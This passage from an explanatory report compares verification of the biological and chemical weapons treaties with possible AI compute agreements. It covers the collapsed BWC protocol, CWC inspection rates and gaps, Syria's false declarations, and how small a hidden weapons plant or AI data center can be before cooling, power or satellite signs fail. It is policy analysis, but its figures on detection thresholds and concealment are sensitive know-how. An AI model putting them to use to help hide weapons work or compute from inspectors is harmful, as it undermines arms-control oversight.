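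Declarations and visits would have made such projects harder to keep secret, so some critics suspected that protecting this secrecy was the real reason for rejecting the protocol. The suspicion fits Rosenberg's report that American negotiators had demanded loopholes for biodefense. Mahley had also given protecting biodefense as one of his reasons, but his stated concern was that the protocol would expose weak points to an attacker.

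The dates suggest that the projects were at most a contributing cause. The United States had argued since 1991 that the BWC could not be verified, and the projects began in the late 1990s or later. They could have hardened that position, but no public evidence shows that they decided the outcome.

The Harvard Sussex editorial argued that secrecy could also backfire. If a country routinely declared the location and general nature of its biodefense work, this would mostly reassure other governments. But if the same facts came out in a newspaper, they could strengthen the position of officials elsewhere who wanted to do provocative or prohibited work.

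### Objections from other governments

Most participating states supported the protocol in July 2001, but some governments other than the United States had earlier resisted the composite text. Pearson and colleagues report that in the first two days of the July session, speakers representing more than 50 of the roughly 55 participating states said the composite text should be the basis for adopting a protocol that year. In the spring, however, seven governments, including China, Iran and Pakistan, had wanted to go back to the older draft, with all its disputed passages.

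Some of them may have changed their minds. But declaring support also carried little risk by then, because diplomats expected Washington to reject the text. Rosenberg, who blamed the United States for the crisis, wrote that its silence in the spring had let China, Libya, Cuba, Iran and Pakistan use it as a shield for their own views. The United States rejected the text before a final negotiation could show whether these governments would have accepted it.

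The objections were also about real difficulties that a different American president would not have removed. Pakistan's wish to refuse investigations on national security grounds resembled Mahley's concern for biodefense, and the dispute over export controls was about access to dual-use technology.

The consensus rule made each objection more powerful. The BioWeapons Prevention Project, a network of civil society groups that reports on BWC meetings, recalls in *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025) that some delegates wanted to carry on in 2001 after the American rejection. The rule prevented this. The other countries could have drawn up a separate treaty, but it would not have covered the United States.

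### The Working Group of 2022–2026

BWC members did not seriously return to verification until December 2022, when their Ninth Review Conference created a Working Group on strengthening the treaty. The group's mandate, reprinted in its *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025), covers seven subjects, including "compliance and verification" and international cooperation, and allows for "possible legally-binding measures". The group received 15 working days a year from 2023 to 2026 and also has to decide by consensus. The conference said the new group did not replace the dormant Ad Hoc Group.

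The Working Group's main proposal on verification is to create another group, open to all members, that would discuss the subject after the next review conference in 2027. It has not tried to write an inspection system. The BioWeapons Prevention Project reported that a draft from August 2025 would have the new group consider the political, technical, legal, personnel and financial aspects of any proposed measure. An initial estimate put 20 days of meetings a year at about $600,000, or roughly 30 percent of the BWC's annual budget, and actual verification would cost far more.

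The October 2025 draft also recommends voluntary transparency measures and a shared collection of lessons from them. It states that such activities are "not a substitute for verification" but could inform discussion of it.

The review conference had urged the Working Group to finish by the end of 2025. When the December 2025 session closed, members had agreed on only about half of the draft report, and they scheduled three more sessions for 2026.

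By February 2026 members had reached a clear consensus in favor of the new verification group, according to the BioWeapons Prevention Project's *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). They still disagreed about its task. Some insisted that only legally binding measures can verify anything, while others thought voluntary measures could usefully supplement binding ones. The United States wanted the group to concentrate on Articles I and II of the treaty, which ban biological weapons and require their destruction. Many others wanted a wider scope, and some wanted to include Article X, which promises cooperation in peaceful biology. The same demand for cooperation had complicated the 1994 mandate.

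Delegates reached a compromise at the August 2026 session. According to a United Nations transcript of the last day, the Dutch facilitator presented three topics for the verification group, modeled on Article I: prohibited activities; agents and toxins, including their quantities; and equipment and means of delivery. The chair asked whether everyone could accept the wording, and nobody objected.

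By the end of that session, members had formally or provisionally agreed on 93.5 percent of the draft report's text, according to the secretariat's count, cited in the BioWeapons Prevention Project's *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). The report was further from completion than that figure suggests, because no state is bound by its agreement to a paragraph unless the members adopt the whole document, and the remaining passages included some of the hardest. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) singles out the old dispute over controls on transfers of biological materials and technology. Iran and Russia had objected to the draft's general direction at recent sessions, while most other delegations broadly supported it. American delegates had again raised questions about the words "legally-binding".

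The group's last five working days are its tenth session, on December 7–11, 2026. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, warned in August that without agreement the whole process could implode. Even if the group fully succeeded, the treaty's members would get only a forum for discussing verification, more than 25 years after Mahley's speech.

### The American proposal to use AI

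The United States has shown a new interest in verifying the BWC. In September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an international effort to enforce the treaty, using an AI verification system. That December, American officials held an event in Geneva to discuss the idea. The BioWeapons Prevention Project's *A brief Meeting of States Parties and a chance for more consultations* (2025) reports that Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, attended. The Project took his presence as a sign of political attention but said that many aspects of the proposal were unresolved.

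AI could plausibly help with the off-site measures that the VEREX experts studied in 1992–93. Software can search trade records, scientific papers and satellite images much faster than a small staff, and it might find suspicious combinations of purchases that people would miss. It would be less useful for judging what a dual-use fermenter is for, since the evidence may exist only inside the building or in its operators' plans. Members would also have to agree on who supplies the data, who runs the software, and whether a suspicious result gives anyone the right to visit the site.

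### How much technology explains

Technology largely explains why biological weapons did not get a verification system as strong as the one for chemical weapons. The protocol's supporters had no solution to the problems of finding and judging biological sites, so they defended the protocol as a deterrent.

Biology does not explain why governments ended up with no inspections at all. The trials and the visits to Russia suggest that a weaker system would have had some value, particularly if it could follow up on intelligence. Whether that value justified the risk to business and defense secrets was a political judgment. The Clinton administration faced the same biology and kept negotiating. The Bush administration withdrew, which was enough to block an agreement because the talks required consensus.

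The technical problems also made that refusal easier. Even the protocol's supporters promised only modest benefits, so a government with secrets to protect gave up little by rejecting it, and several other governments had their own reasons to let it fail. An AI agreement could collapse in the same way if inspectors could learn something useful but not enough to outweigh the most powerful parties' desire for secrecy.

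## Why can the chemical industry be inspected, and what do inspections miss?

Inspectors can check the chemical industry because a military stockpile takes tons of ingredients and a plant that is hard to disguise. The CWC therefore requires declarations and visits of a kind that governments failed to agree on for biology. This system has worked well for declared stockpiles and known factories, but much worse for small quantities, unlisted chemicals and a government that lied in its declaration.

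### From declaration to report

The treaty bans any toxic chemical intended for use as a weapon, whether or not it is listed. Inspectors cannot see intentions, so an annex sorts the chemicals of most concern into three lists called schedules. Schedule 1 contains weapons agents such as sarin and mustard gas, along with some close precursors that have few peaceful uses. Schedule 2 consists mostly of precursors that industry uses in modest amounts. Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry makes in bulk, such as phosgene, which was used as a poison gas in the First World War and is now used to make plastics.

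A fourth category covers plants that make large amounts of unlisted organic (carbon-based) chemicals, since some of these plants could switch to making weapons agents. The treaty's Verification Annex sets the yearly quantities above which a site must be declared and those above which it is open to routine inspection.

| Chemicals | Declare above | Inspect above | Longest routine visit |
|---|---|---|---|
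| Schedule 1 | 100 grams for research or medicine; any amount for defense against chemical weapons | Same | No fixed limit |
| Schedule 2 | 1 ton for most; 1 or 100 kilograms for three especially dangerous chemicals | 10 tons for most; 10 kilograms or 1 ton for those three | 96 hours |
| Schedule 3 | 30 tons | 200 tons | 24 hours |
| Unlisted organic chemicals | 200 tons in total, or 30 tons of one containing phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine | 200 tons | 24 hours |

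The figure is lower for phosphorus, sulfur and fluorine because the classic weapons contain such elements. Nerve agents contain phosphorus, and mustard gas contains sulfur. Plants that make only explosives or hydrocarbons are exempt.

Each government gathers the figures from its own industry. Britain contacts about 350 organizations a year, according to the UK government's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act*, and British law requires them to answer and to admit inspectors. In 62 other member countries, the national law needed to carry out the treaty is missing or incomplete, according to the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Thirtieth Session of the Conference* (2025).

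The OPCW then chooses which sites to visit. It picks Schedule 2 plants partly by the risk they pose, and Schedule 3 plants and makers of unlisted chemicals largely at random. The treaty caps each country's yearly visits for the last two groups combined at three plus 5 percent of its inspectable sites in those groups, up to a maximum of 20. A country with 100 such sites therefore receives at most eight visits a year.

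A Schedule 2 plant gets 48 hours' notice of an inspection, and plants in the last two groups get 120. At a Schedule 2 plant, the staff brief the inspectors, who then follow the material from the delivery point through the pipes and reaction vessels to the product store and the waste treatment area. They compare the plant's records with the quantities it declared, check whether any of the chemical could have gone to a forbidden use, and look for signs of Schedule 1 agents. At plants in the last two groups, they mainly check that the activities match the declaration and that nobody is making a Schedule 1 agent. They rarely take samples.

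These questions are narrower than the question of purpose that the VEREX experts faced in biology. A plant that reports using 40 tons of a precursor to make flame retardant should have invoices, flame retardant and waste in amounts that match.

The host can protect its secrets during an inspection through what the treaty calls managed access. It may cover equipment, put away papers, log off computers or let inspectors choose a few rooms at random instead of seeing them all. The treaty spells out these methods for challenge inspections, and plants can use much the same ones in routine inspections. A host that withholds something should try to show in another way that it is complying. The team gives the host its preliminary findings within 24 hours of finishing the inspection. A full report follows within ten days, and the host can comment on it before it goes to the Director-General.

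### Why a large program is hard to hide

Chemical weapons are bulky. A bomb or shell holds kilograms of agent, which wind and heat soon disperse, so an army needs many bombs or shells to affect a battle. Syria, a mid-sized country, declared more than 1,300 tons of chemicals.

Making such quantities also requires unusual equipment. Some ingredients and byproducts corrode ordinary steel, so producers use vessels and pipes lined with glass or made of expensive nickel alloys. Members of the Australia Group control exports of this equipment. A plant also needs scrubbers to remove acid gases from its exhaust, a way of treating toxic waste, and ventilation to protect its workers. An inspector can see all of this and ask what it is for.

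Few companies make the chemicals of most concern, because civilian demand for them is limited and plants are expensive to build. The OPCW's annual report for 2024 (OPCW, 2025) lists 457 declared facilities for Schedule 2 chemicals. Only 229 of them, in 24 countries, handled enough of these chemicals to be subject to inspection. Mahley was referring to these economics when he said that chemistry has few relevant sites.

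His description fits the rest of the industry less well. Drug and pesticide factories have corrosion-resistant vessels and scrubbers too. Many are multipurpose plants, which use the same equipment to make different products from month to month. An inspector can see that such a factory could make weapons agents, but its equipment does not show that it ever has. The treaty's fourth category exists to cover these plants and contains 4,617 of the 5,502 declared facilities.

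### The destruction of declared stockpiles

Eight countries have declared chemical weapons since the treaty took effect. In July 2023 the United States became the last of them to finish destroying its stocks. By then inspectors had verified the destruction of all 70,494 tons of Category 1 weapons that the eight had declared. Under the treaty, that category consists mainly of weapons based on Schedule 1 chemicals. Fourteen countries had declared 97 former weapons factories. The OPCW has certified that they destroyed 74 and converted the other 23 to peaceful uses.

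The Chemical Weapons Convention has verifiably eliminated more weapons of mass destruction than any other treaty, but its inspectors had the easier of the two verification tasks because the owners had admitted what they possessed and where it was. Inspectors could count the containers, watch the destruction and compare the total with the declaration.

Some declared weapons remain. Japan left large numbers of chemical munitions in China during the Second World War, and the two countries are still digging them up. By October 2025 they had recovered 170,762 items, and the OPCW had verified the destruction of 133,659. Four countries are outside the treaty, so inspectors have no routine access to them.

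### Five thousand sites and 200 inspections

Mahley thought an inspectorate of realistic size could visit every relevant chemical plant regularly. The OPCW's figures for 2024 support this only for the most dangerous chemicals. The last column below is the number of inspectable sites divided by the number visited that year.

| Type of site | Open to inspection | Inspected in 2024 | Average gap between visits at that pace |
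|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 28 | 11 | 2.5 years |
| Schedule 2 | 229 | 42 | 5.5 years |
| Schedule 3 | 374 | 10 | 37 years |
| Unlisted organic chemicals | 4,441 | 137 | 32 years |

If each year's draw were purely random, a plant in the last group would have about a 3 percent chance of a visit in any year and a 27 percent chance over ten years. The visit would last a day at most. A violator would have five days to stop production and clean up, although removing every trace from a large plant is difficult.

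More money would shorten the gaps between inspections, but not by much. The OPCW carried out 241 industry inspections a year before the COVID-19 pandemic. It planned 200 for 2025 and 210 for 2026, and intends to return to 241 in 2027. At that rate, the average gap across all types of site would still be 21 years. The budget decision of the OPCW (2025) provides €82.9 million for 2026, including €33.2 million for verification. That total is more than 40 times what BWC members spend on their treaty each year, but it depends on governments paying on time. In October 2025, late payments, some from major contributors, forced the organization to use up its entire cash reserve.

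Most of what inspectors find is faulty paperwork. The 200 industry inspections of 2024 recorded no "uncertainties", but 11 raised issues that needed further attention, and after 108 of them the inspectors recommended adding information to the declaration. Another three teams arrived at plants that were not open to inspection, because the declarations had been filled in wrongly. Trade figures are worse, since the two countries' accounts did not match for 567 of the 807 transfers of Schedule 2 and Schedule 3 chemicals that members declared above the reporting threshold for 2023. So many innocent errors would make a deliberate one harder to notice.

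The lack of serious findings could mean that the industry obeys the treaty or that violators avoid declared plants, and the inspection results cannot show which. If violators do avoid declared plants, inspections would still be a partial success by Rosenberg's argument about driving violators into secret sites. That argument is stronger for chemistry than for biology, because a secret chemical plant of military size is expensive to build and hard to hide.

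### Poisons in small amounts

In March 2018 attackers in Salisbury, England, poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer, and his daughter with a Novichok, one of a family of nerve agents that Soviet chemists developed. Both survived. A local woman, Dawn Sturgess, died that July after her partner found a discarded perfume bottle containing the agent. Britain blamed Russian military intelligence, and Russia denied involvement. Less than six months before the attack, the OPCW had confirmed that Russia had destroyed its entire declared chemical weapons stockpile.

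Novichok agents were not on any of the schedules until members added them to Schedule 1 in 2019. Using one as a weapon was already illegal, because the ban covers any poison used for that purpose, but the rules for declaring Schedule 1 chemicals did not apply to them. The schedules define whole families of related compounds and have become very long. The OPCW's *Handbook on Chemicals* (2024) contains 2,236 scheduled chemicals that members have declared or that are new to Schedule 1.

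Adding chemicals to the treaty's list closes a legal gap but does not help inspectors find a laboratory that makes them. In 2017 assassins at Kuala Lumpur airport killed Kim Jong-nam, the half-brother of North Korea's leader, with VX, which had been on Schedule 1 from the start. North Korea has never joined the treaty, but a member state could make the same amount almost as easily. Laboratories that make less than 100 grams of Schedule 1 chemicals a year for research or medicine do not have to declare themselves, so inspectors have no complete list of places with the necessary skills. The treaty's definition of a chemical weapons production facility also excludes any facility that can make less than a ton a year. Making weapons there is still forbidden, but the rules for declaring and destroying weapons factories do not apply.

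Inspectors also have no right to routinely check stocks of tear gas and similar riot control agents, which governments may keep for riots but may not use in war. By the end of 2024, 137 members had declared such stocks. Three times in 2024 and 2025, the OPCW reported that laboratories had found the tear gas CS in samples that Ukraine had collected near the front line. Fernando Arias, then the OPCW's Director-General, told members in November 2025 that his staff could not verify that governments used these chemicals only for riot control.

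### Syria's false declaration

The OPCW began to doubt Syria's declaration soon after the country joined in 2013. Its specialists cross-checked documents, interviewed Syrian officials and analyzed samples, and by the end of 2024 they had raised 26 issues. In response, Syria amended its declaration 20 times, admitting to another production facility, four research sites, work on six more warfare agents and a substantial number of munitions. The specialists considered only seven of the 26 issues resolved.

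The inspectors could therefore show that the declaration was incomplete, but they could not find most of what was missing. They also had special rights in Syria. From 2016 the OPCW's Executive Council required twice-yearly inspections at two sites of the Syrian Scientific Studies and Research Centre, with access to every room. In 2018 inspectors detected a Schedule 2 chemical at one of these sites, and Syria still had not explained it six years later.

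After Bashar al-Assad's government fell on December 8, 2024, the new authorities let the inspectors in. According to the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (May 2026), Syria had declared 26 locations connected with chemical weapons, but the OPCW now has information that more than 100 others may have been involved. Its teams had visited over 20 locations and judged that at least four might have required a declaration. Samples from buried barrels contained two warfare agents. In early May 2026, a team found dozens of bombs and rockets, along with chemicals, equipment and thousands of pages of documents, at several undeclared sites on the northern coast and in central Syria.

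Arias had already told members in 2025 that the old government deliberately left important parts of its program out of the declaration. The new government has since amended the declaration again, adding a production facility, a chemical used to make nerve agents, empty munitions and two storage sites, according to *Syria moves to destroy chemical weapons remnants, pursue accountability* (Hammoud, 2026), a report for the Syrian state news agency. In August 2026 inspectors verified the destruction of 42 of the aerial bombs, as the OPCW's new head, Sabrina Dallafior, told members in November (*OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons*, Asharq Al-Awsat, 2026). Syria has also handed over about 100,000 documents (*Syria submits 100,000 documents on deposed regime’s chemical program*, Jeles, 2026).

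Searches remain slow even when the host country cooperates. Roads to some sites must be cleared of mines, and in March 2026 the OPCW withdrew its staff for several weeks because of fighting in the region. Near Aleppo, 75 undeclared cylinders disappeared after Syria had reported them to the inspectors, and the army opened an investigation.

The weapons found so far are few compared with the 1,300 tons that Syria gave up, so its declaration did lead to the removal of a large arsenal. But the weapons the government kept were still dangerous. Some of the bombs are of the type used in the April 2017 attack on Khan Shaykhun, which killed dozens of people more than three years after Syria joined the treaty. The OPCW also warned in May that the 19 open issues involve large quantities of agents and munitions that Syria may never have declared.

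Similarly, a new government in Libya declared hidden chemical munitions after Muammar Gaddafi fell in 2011. In both countries, the full extent of the deception began to emerge only when those responsible lost power.

### Why nobody requests a challenge inspection

The CWC allows members to request challenge inspections of suspected hidden sites, but none has done so in almost 30 years. The OPCW still trains its inspectors to carry them out.

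Governments have good reasons not to request an inspection. A request amounts to a public accusation, and an inspection that finds nothing would embarrass the accuser and help the accused. The requesting state may have to reveal how it learned about the site. It may also fear that the other side will demand an inspection in return.

The treaty also gives a guilty state time to remove evidence. The host may take up to 108 hours after the team reaches its border to let inspectors into the site. With the minimum notice of 12 hours, that makes five days. Nobody could dismantle a large plant unnoticed in that time, especially since inspectors can monitor the exits once they reach the perimeter. But a few people could easily clear out a small laboratory.

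Members have used milder procedures instead. Ukraine asked the OPCW to send teams and help identify the chemicals in samples that Ukrainian investigators had collected. In 2025 Benin, Chad and Mauritania formally asked Sudan to respond to allegations that chemical weapons had been used there, and the countries began a dialogue under the Executive Council. Arias reminded members that his staff could not go further without a properly supported request, because the Secretariat "has no authority to seize itself of any matter".

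The right to request a challenge inspection could deter violations even if nobody uses it, since a government can't be sure that its rivals never will. Syria's record is evidence against relying on this deterrent. Members doubted Syria's declaration for a decade without requesting a challenge inspection, although inspectors' special rights there made one less necessary. The penalty they imposed was modest. They suspended Syria's voting rights in the OPCW in 2021, more than seven years after it joined, and restored them in July 2026, as Euronews' *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026) reports.

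### Where chemistry begins to resemble biology

Chemicals can increasingly be made in smaller, more adaptable equipment. In a flow reactor, for example, ingredients react as they move through narrow channels, so a compact device running day and night can replace a much larger vessel. Arias pointed to fentanyl, an opioid that can kill in tiny doses and that some governments fear as a weapon. New technology has made it faster, easier and cheaper to produce, and he told members that this "poses a threat to the verification regime".

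Even with smaller equipment, anyone who wants a hundred tons of nerve agent needs a comparable tonnage of ingredients and has to dispose of the waste. The threat from smaller equipment is greatest for very potent chemicals, because a violator needs so little of them that neither the plant nor its supplies would attract attention.

Companies already use engineered yeast and bacteria to make drugs and other chemicals in fermenters, the same dual-use equipment that made biological inspections so difficult. The CWC's rules for unlisted chemicals refer to production "by synthesis", and in 2024 members were still discussing how to treat processes that use living organisms. If the rules don't cover such a process, a plant that uses it may not have to declare itself under the CWC, and the BWC has no mandatory declarations.

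The two treaties overlap on toxins such as ricin, a poison from castor beans, which is on Schedule 1 of the CWC and is also banned by the BWC. The OPCW held its first trial test of laboratories' ability to identify biological toxins in 2024–25, and 23 of the 28 participants got the maximum score. Better laboratories help once someone has a sample, but they don't help inspectors choose which of the world's many fermenters to sample.

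Mahley's distinction between chemistry and biology therefore depends on quantity. Inspectors can verify limits on chemical weapons at industrial scale, where a program needs recognizable plants, large purchases and years of work. They face much the same difficulty as in biology when the quantity is only enough for an assassination, or for a terrorist attack like those of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo in the 1990s. The chemical treaty is an encouraging precedent for AI only if a serious violation needs something comparable to an industrial plant.

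## How small can a hidden facility be?

A plant for making biological weapons can fit in one room. Making a chemical arsenal of military size takes a factory, although a small laboratory can make enough poison for a murder. For AI, the size depends on which limit a violator wants to break. Breaking one proposed cap on training compute would require a site that draws more than 100 megawatts (MW), as much as a small city, while a facility that fits in a single shipping container could break another.

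Size matters because people looking for a secret site usually start outside it. They can look for an odd building, a heavy power supply, waste heat, chemical residue or an unexplained workforce. A smaller site leaves fewer of these signs. It also resembles many more legitimate buildings, so each sign is weaker evidence.

### A germ plant in Nevada

In the late 1990s the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency, which works against weapons of mass destruction, set up a small germ plant at the Nevada Test Site. The agency wanted to learn how hard such a plant was to build and whether anyone could detect it from outside. The work, called Project Bacchus, was one of the three secret biodefense projects that became public in September 2001.

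AlterNet's *A Visit to a Government Germ Factory* (2001) describes a room no fancier than a standard biology laboratory, about 20 by 10 feet (19 square meters), in a disused recreation hall. The hall measured 120 by 40 feet and stood near other buildings of roughly the same size, according to *Nevada Test Site*, a page from the defense information group GlobalSecurity. All the equipment was commercially available. AlterNet puts the cost at $1.6 million, and GlobalSecurity puts it at roughly $1 million.

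The plant ran twice, in November 1999 and August 2000. It produced only harmless bacteria that form spores, as anthrax does, and the U.S. Department of Defense's *News Briefing* (2001) confirms that no real warfare agents were involved. *U.S. Germ Warfare Research Pushes Treaty Limits* (Miller, Engelberg and Broad, 2001) reports that Pentagon officials said the project showed how easily a terrorist or hostile state could build a plant able to make pounds of deadly germs. Former officials also told the reporters that the Pentagon had not informed the White House of the plant, so a project this cheap can go unnoticed even inside the government that pays for it.

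Bacchus provides good evidence about size and cost but no public evidence about detection. The agency's spokeswoman would not tell AlterNet which outward signs the team had found, if any, or how many people had worked there. The team also had an easier job than a real violator, since it did not have to obtain a dangerous strain, protect its workers from one or turn the product into a weapon.

The Office of Technology Assessment's *Technologies Underlying Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1993), written for the US Congress, estimates that a plant able to supply a large biological arsenal might cost less than $10 million. A few kilograms of agent could be militarily significant. At the research stage, no outward sign clearly separated weapons work from vaccine work.

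The study found that searchers had one advantage in 1993, which was that the biotechnology industry was still young and a violator had relatively few legitimate sites to hide among. In 2001, Mahley spoke of thousands or tens of thousands of relevant facilities in the United States alone. Governments that want large stocks may still build something much bigger than a room, as Iraq did at Al Hakam, but searchers can't count on that, and a small facility might not be found.

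### The size of a chemical plant

Chemical weapons cost more than biological weapons because an army needs much more of them. The Office of Technology Assessment estimated that a sophisticated plant for one class of nerve agents would cost $30–50 million in 1993 prices, or about half that without modern waste handling. Those sums would be a little more than twice as large in today's money. An arsenal of hundreds of tons would cost tens of millions of dollars.

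The study warns against relying on corrosion-resistant vessels and other unusual equipment to identify such plants. A government that cared little about its workers or the environment could do without some of it. A civilian plant that already made certain pesticides or flame retardants could switch to nerve agents within weeks or months, and its buildings would look the same afterward.

In 1993, no highly reliable technology existed for detecting chemical weapons production from outside a plant. There were also hundreds of times more civilian chemical plants than nuclear facilities, so a suspicious feature at one chemical plant was weaker evidence. According to the study, analysts would combine many weak signs, such as the plant's layout, traces in its waste, signs of exposure among its workers and weapons tests elsewhere.

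Mahley's claim that chemical sites are recognizable is therefore more reliable for an inspector inside the plant than for an analyst with a satellite photograph, which often shows only that the site is a chemical plant.

### Aum Shinrikyo's two programs

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday cult, tried to make both biological and chemical weapons in the early 1990s. The two programs shared leaders and funding, which makes them unusually easy to compare.

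The cult built its main plant for the nerve agent sarin in Satyan 7, a supposed shrine in a village near Mount Fuji. Japan's Ministry of Justice says the cult worked on the plant from about November 1993 to late December 1994, nearly completed it, and ran it to produce sarin. In June 1994, cult members released sarin in the city of Matsumoto, killing several people and making hundreds ill. According to the Foreign Correspondents' Club of Japan, the newspaper *Yomiuri Shimbun* reported sarin residue in the soil outside Satyan 7 on its front page on January 1, 1995.

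Outsiders could find this evidence without entering the building. It became public 11 weeks before March 20, when the cult attacked the Tokyo subway while the police were still preparing to raid its sites. By then the conspicuous plant, Satyan 7, was out of service, and the cult made the sarin for the attack elsewhere.

The biological program was also large, but it failed. Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* draws on interviews with cult members, some of them on death row, by a team under Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary. The team estimated that the cult had produced some 450 metric tons of liquid meant to contain botulinum toxin. The cult later made 10–20 tons of a slurry meant to cause anthrax. Members sprayed both around Tokyo, and apparently nobody fell ill. One member reportedly fell into a tank of the supposed toxin and nearly drowned, but showed no symptoms afterward.

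Bleek thinks the cult most likely never had a dangerous strain of either organism, and he expects that several other problems would have stopped the program even if it had. The head of the program had studied veterinary medicine and virology but lacked practical experience with bacteria. When his team's report came out, Danzig said that growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel", while a trained chemist can follow a recipe (quoted in Global Security Newswire, *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat*, 2011).

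Having a facility is therefore a poor indicator of the ability to use it. Specialists in Nevada succeeded with one room and harmless bacteria, while Aum Shinrikyo, a rich cult, failed with tons of equipment and product. Lack of skill offers some protection against groups like Aum, but much less against a government, which can hire experienced microbiologists whose skill can't be seen from outside a building.

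The biological program did leave one sign. Neighbors complained about a foul smell when the cult sprayed its slurry from a roof, and the police came and took samples. Nobody tested them until after the subway attack. Small facilities are hard to find partly because they leave only faint clues, and officials have to decide which of many such clues deserve attention.

### What gives a data center away

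The largest AI data centers are much bigger than any weapons plant described so far. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* (2026) estimates that Google's site in Omaha, Nebraska, holds 199,000 H100-equivalents, has 237 MW of power for its computers and cost $9 billion. That comes to about $45,000 and 1.2 kilowatts (kW) per H100-equivalent.

Satellites can easily photograph a large AI data center. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* lists identifying features, including very large halls, electrical substations, rows of backup generators and clusters of big round cooling fans. A hall of similar size with only trucks and loading bays around it is probably a warehouse. Successive pictures also show construction, which can take months or years. In case studies of sites in the United Arab Emirates and Memphis, Tennessee, the pictures contradicted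 some of what the companies had announced.

But that work mainly covers sites of at least 50–100 MW. Smaller data centers may occupy existing city buildings and have no clear outward signs. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how small a data center can be and still be detected, first assuming that the owner makes no effort to hide it.

The main sign of a hidden data center is its cooling equipment. Chips turn almost all the electricity they use into heat, which the owner has to remove. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 MW and fits into a building of roughly 2,000 square meters, less than a third of a soccer field, but it needs large cooling towers or water-cooled chillers (machines that remove heat from circulating water). In the US, 43 percent of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with only 3 percent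 of smaller ones. Many of those smaller buildings have small rooftop units rather than the tall, ground-level arrays a data center needs, so a large array beside a small building is unusual enough to justify a closer look.

A facility a tenth of that size would no longer be unusual. The table gives Koopmanschap and Barten's figures for three sizes. The last column counts only sites that their owners describe as data centers, and the underlying estimates date from 2023.

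| H100-equivalents | Steady power | Typical cooling | Where else the equipment is found | Data centers worldwide with at least this much power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Mostly very large buildings | 335–1,325 |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets, offices | Between about 1,325 and 30,000 |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Packaged air conditioners | 43 percent of US commercial buildings | 10,000–30,000 |

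A site with 100 H100-equivalents fits inside a 12-meter container and has no distinctive equipment outside. Its air conditioner would look no more suspicious to an inspector than a restaurant's.

Electricity records give a second way to search, because data centers run day and night while most businesses use less power after closing time. The records can narrow the list of possible sites, but they can't show which ones are data centers. Smelters, paper mills, chemical plants and cryptocurrency mines also draw steady power at the 10 MW scale. US officials have identified 137 such mines, with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW. A 0.1 MW data center is hard to pick out among mid-size commercial customers. Koopmanschap and Barten say the United States has millions of these customers, although far fewer would draw that much power around the clock.

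The other methods have practical limits. Aircraft take sharper pictures than satellites but need the country's permission to fly over it, and getting electricity records usually requires its help. Sensors for vibration and noise must be close to the building, so they can confirm a suspicion but are of little use for finding a hidden facility. Monitoring internet traffic does not help much either, because most of the data exchanged during training never leaves the site.

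### How firm is the 10 MW limit?

An experiment by Joshua Clymer offers some support for the idea that satellites lose their value for finding data centers below about 10 MW. He built a classifier, a program that labels satellite images as showing a data center or not. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it recognized every data center above 10 MW in the sample and missed all four below, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. One of the four was a small university cluster.

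Four sites are a very small sample, and a program that recognized half of all small data centers would miss all four one time in 16. The sample also contained nothing between 3.2 and 10 MW, so it can't show where in that range the program starts to fail. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their limit comes from a single analysis, and that more effort or secret intelligence methods might find smaller sites.

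The limit could also be too optimistic. Recognizing a data center in a chosen picture is easier than finding one in a whole country. If a program wrongly flagged one building in a thousand, a country with a million large buildings would give inspectors a thousand false leads. Epoch AI, which maps data centers, starts with news reports, permits and company documents, then uses satellite images to confirm the details. It warns that some sites are too obscure to appear in those sources and that the many data centers below 100 MW could together hold a lot of computing power, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. So far it has located the sites of about 15 percent of the world's frontier AI chips, though it was looking only for large facilities.

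A facility's cooling equipment reveals how much power it uses, but newer chips do more computing per watt. Epoch AI expects the Omaha site to reach 904,000 H100-equivalents and 395 MW in the third quarter of 2028, or about 0.44 kW per H100-equivalent. At that rate, a 10 MW building would hold almost 23,000 H100-equivalents, compared with 10,000 at 1 kW each. If the detection limit stays fixed in megawatts, the amount of computing power that can go undetected will therefore grow.

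### Sites that someone hides on purpose

All these figures assume that the owner isn't hiding the site, but a state that breaks an agreement will hide it. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can fully rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they rate a site of 100,000 as difficult to conceal. The owner would have to suppress several independent signs at once, since a building that looks ordinary may still draw an unusually large amount of power. The owner would also need a very large number of untraced chips.

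They give no probability for such a site and say there is large uncertainty about active concealment. Evidence from the nuclear field supports their caution. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, Iraq spent many billions of dollars on its nuclear program before 1991, yet a large part of it went undetected. Western intelligence agencies did not know about one of its methods for enriching uranium until after the Gulf War. Satellites and other sensors have improved greatly since then, but the incentive to plan around them has also grown.

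*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) concludes that a violator is less likely to put its chips under the sea than underground or in a disguised industrial building, though the risk is not zero. One reason is that large training runs need frequent repairs, and technicians often have to unplug, clean or replace parts by hand. Meta's training run for Llama 3, on 16,384 H100s, had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours.

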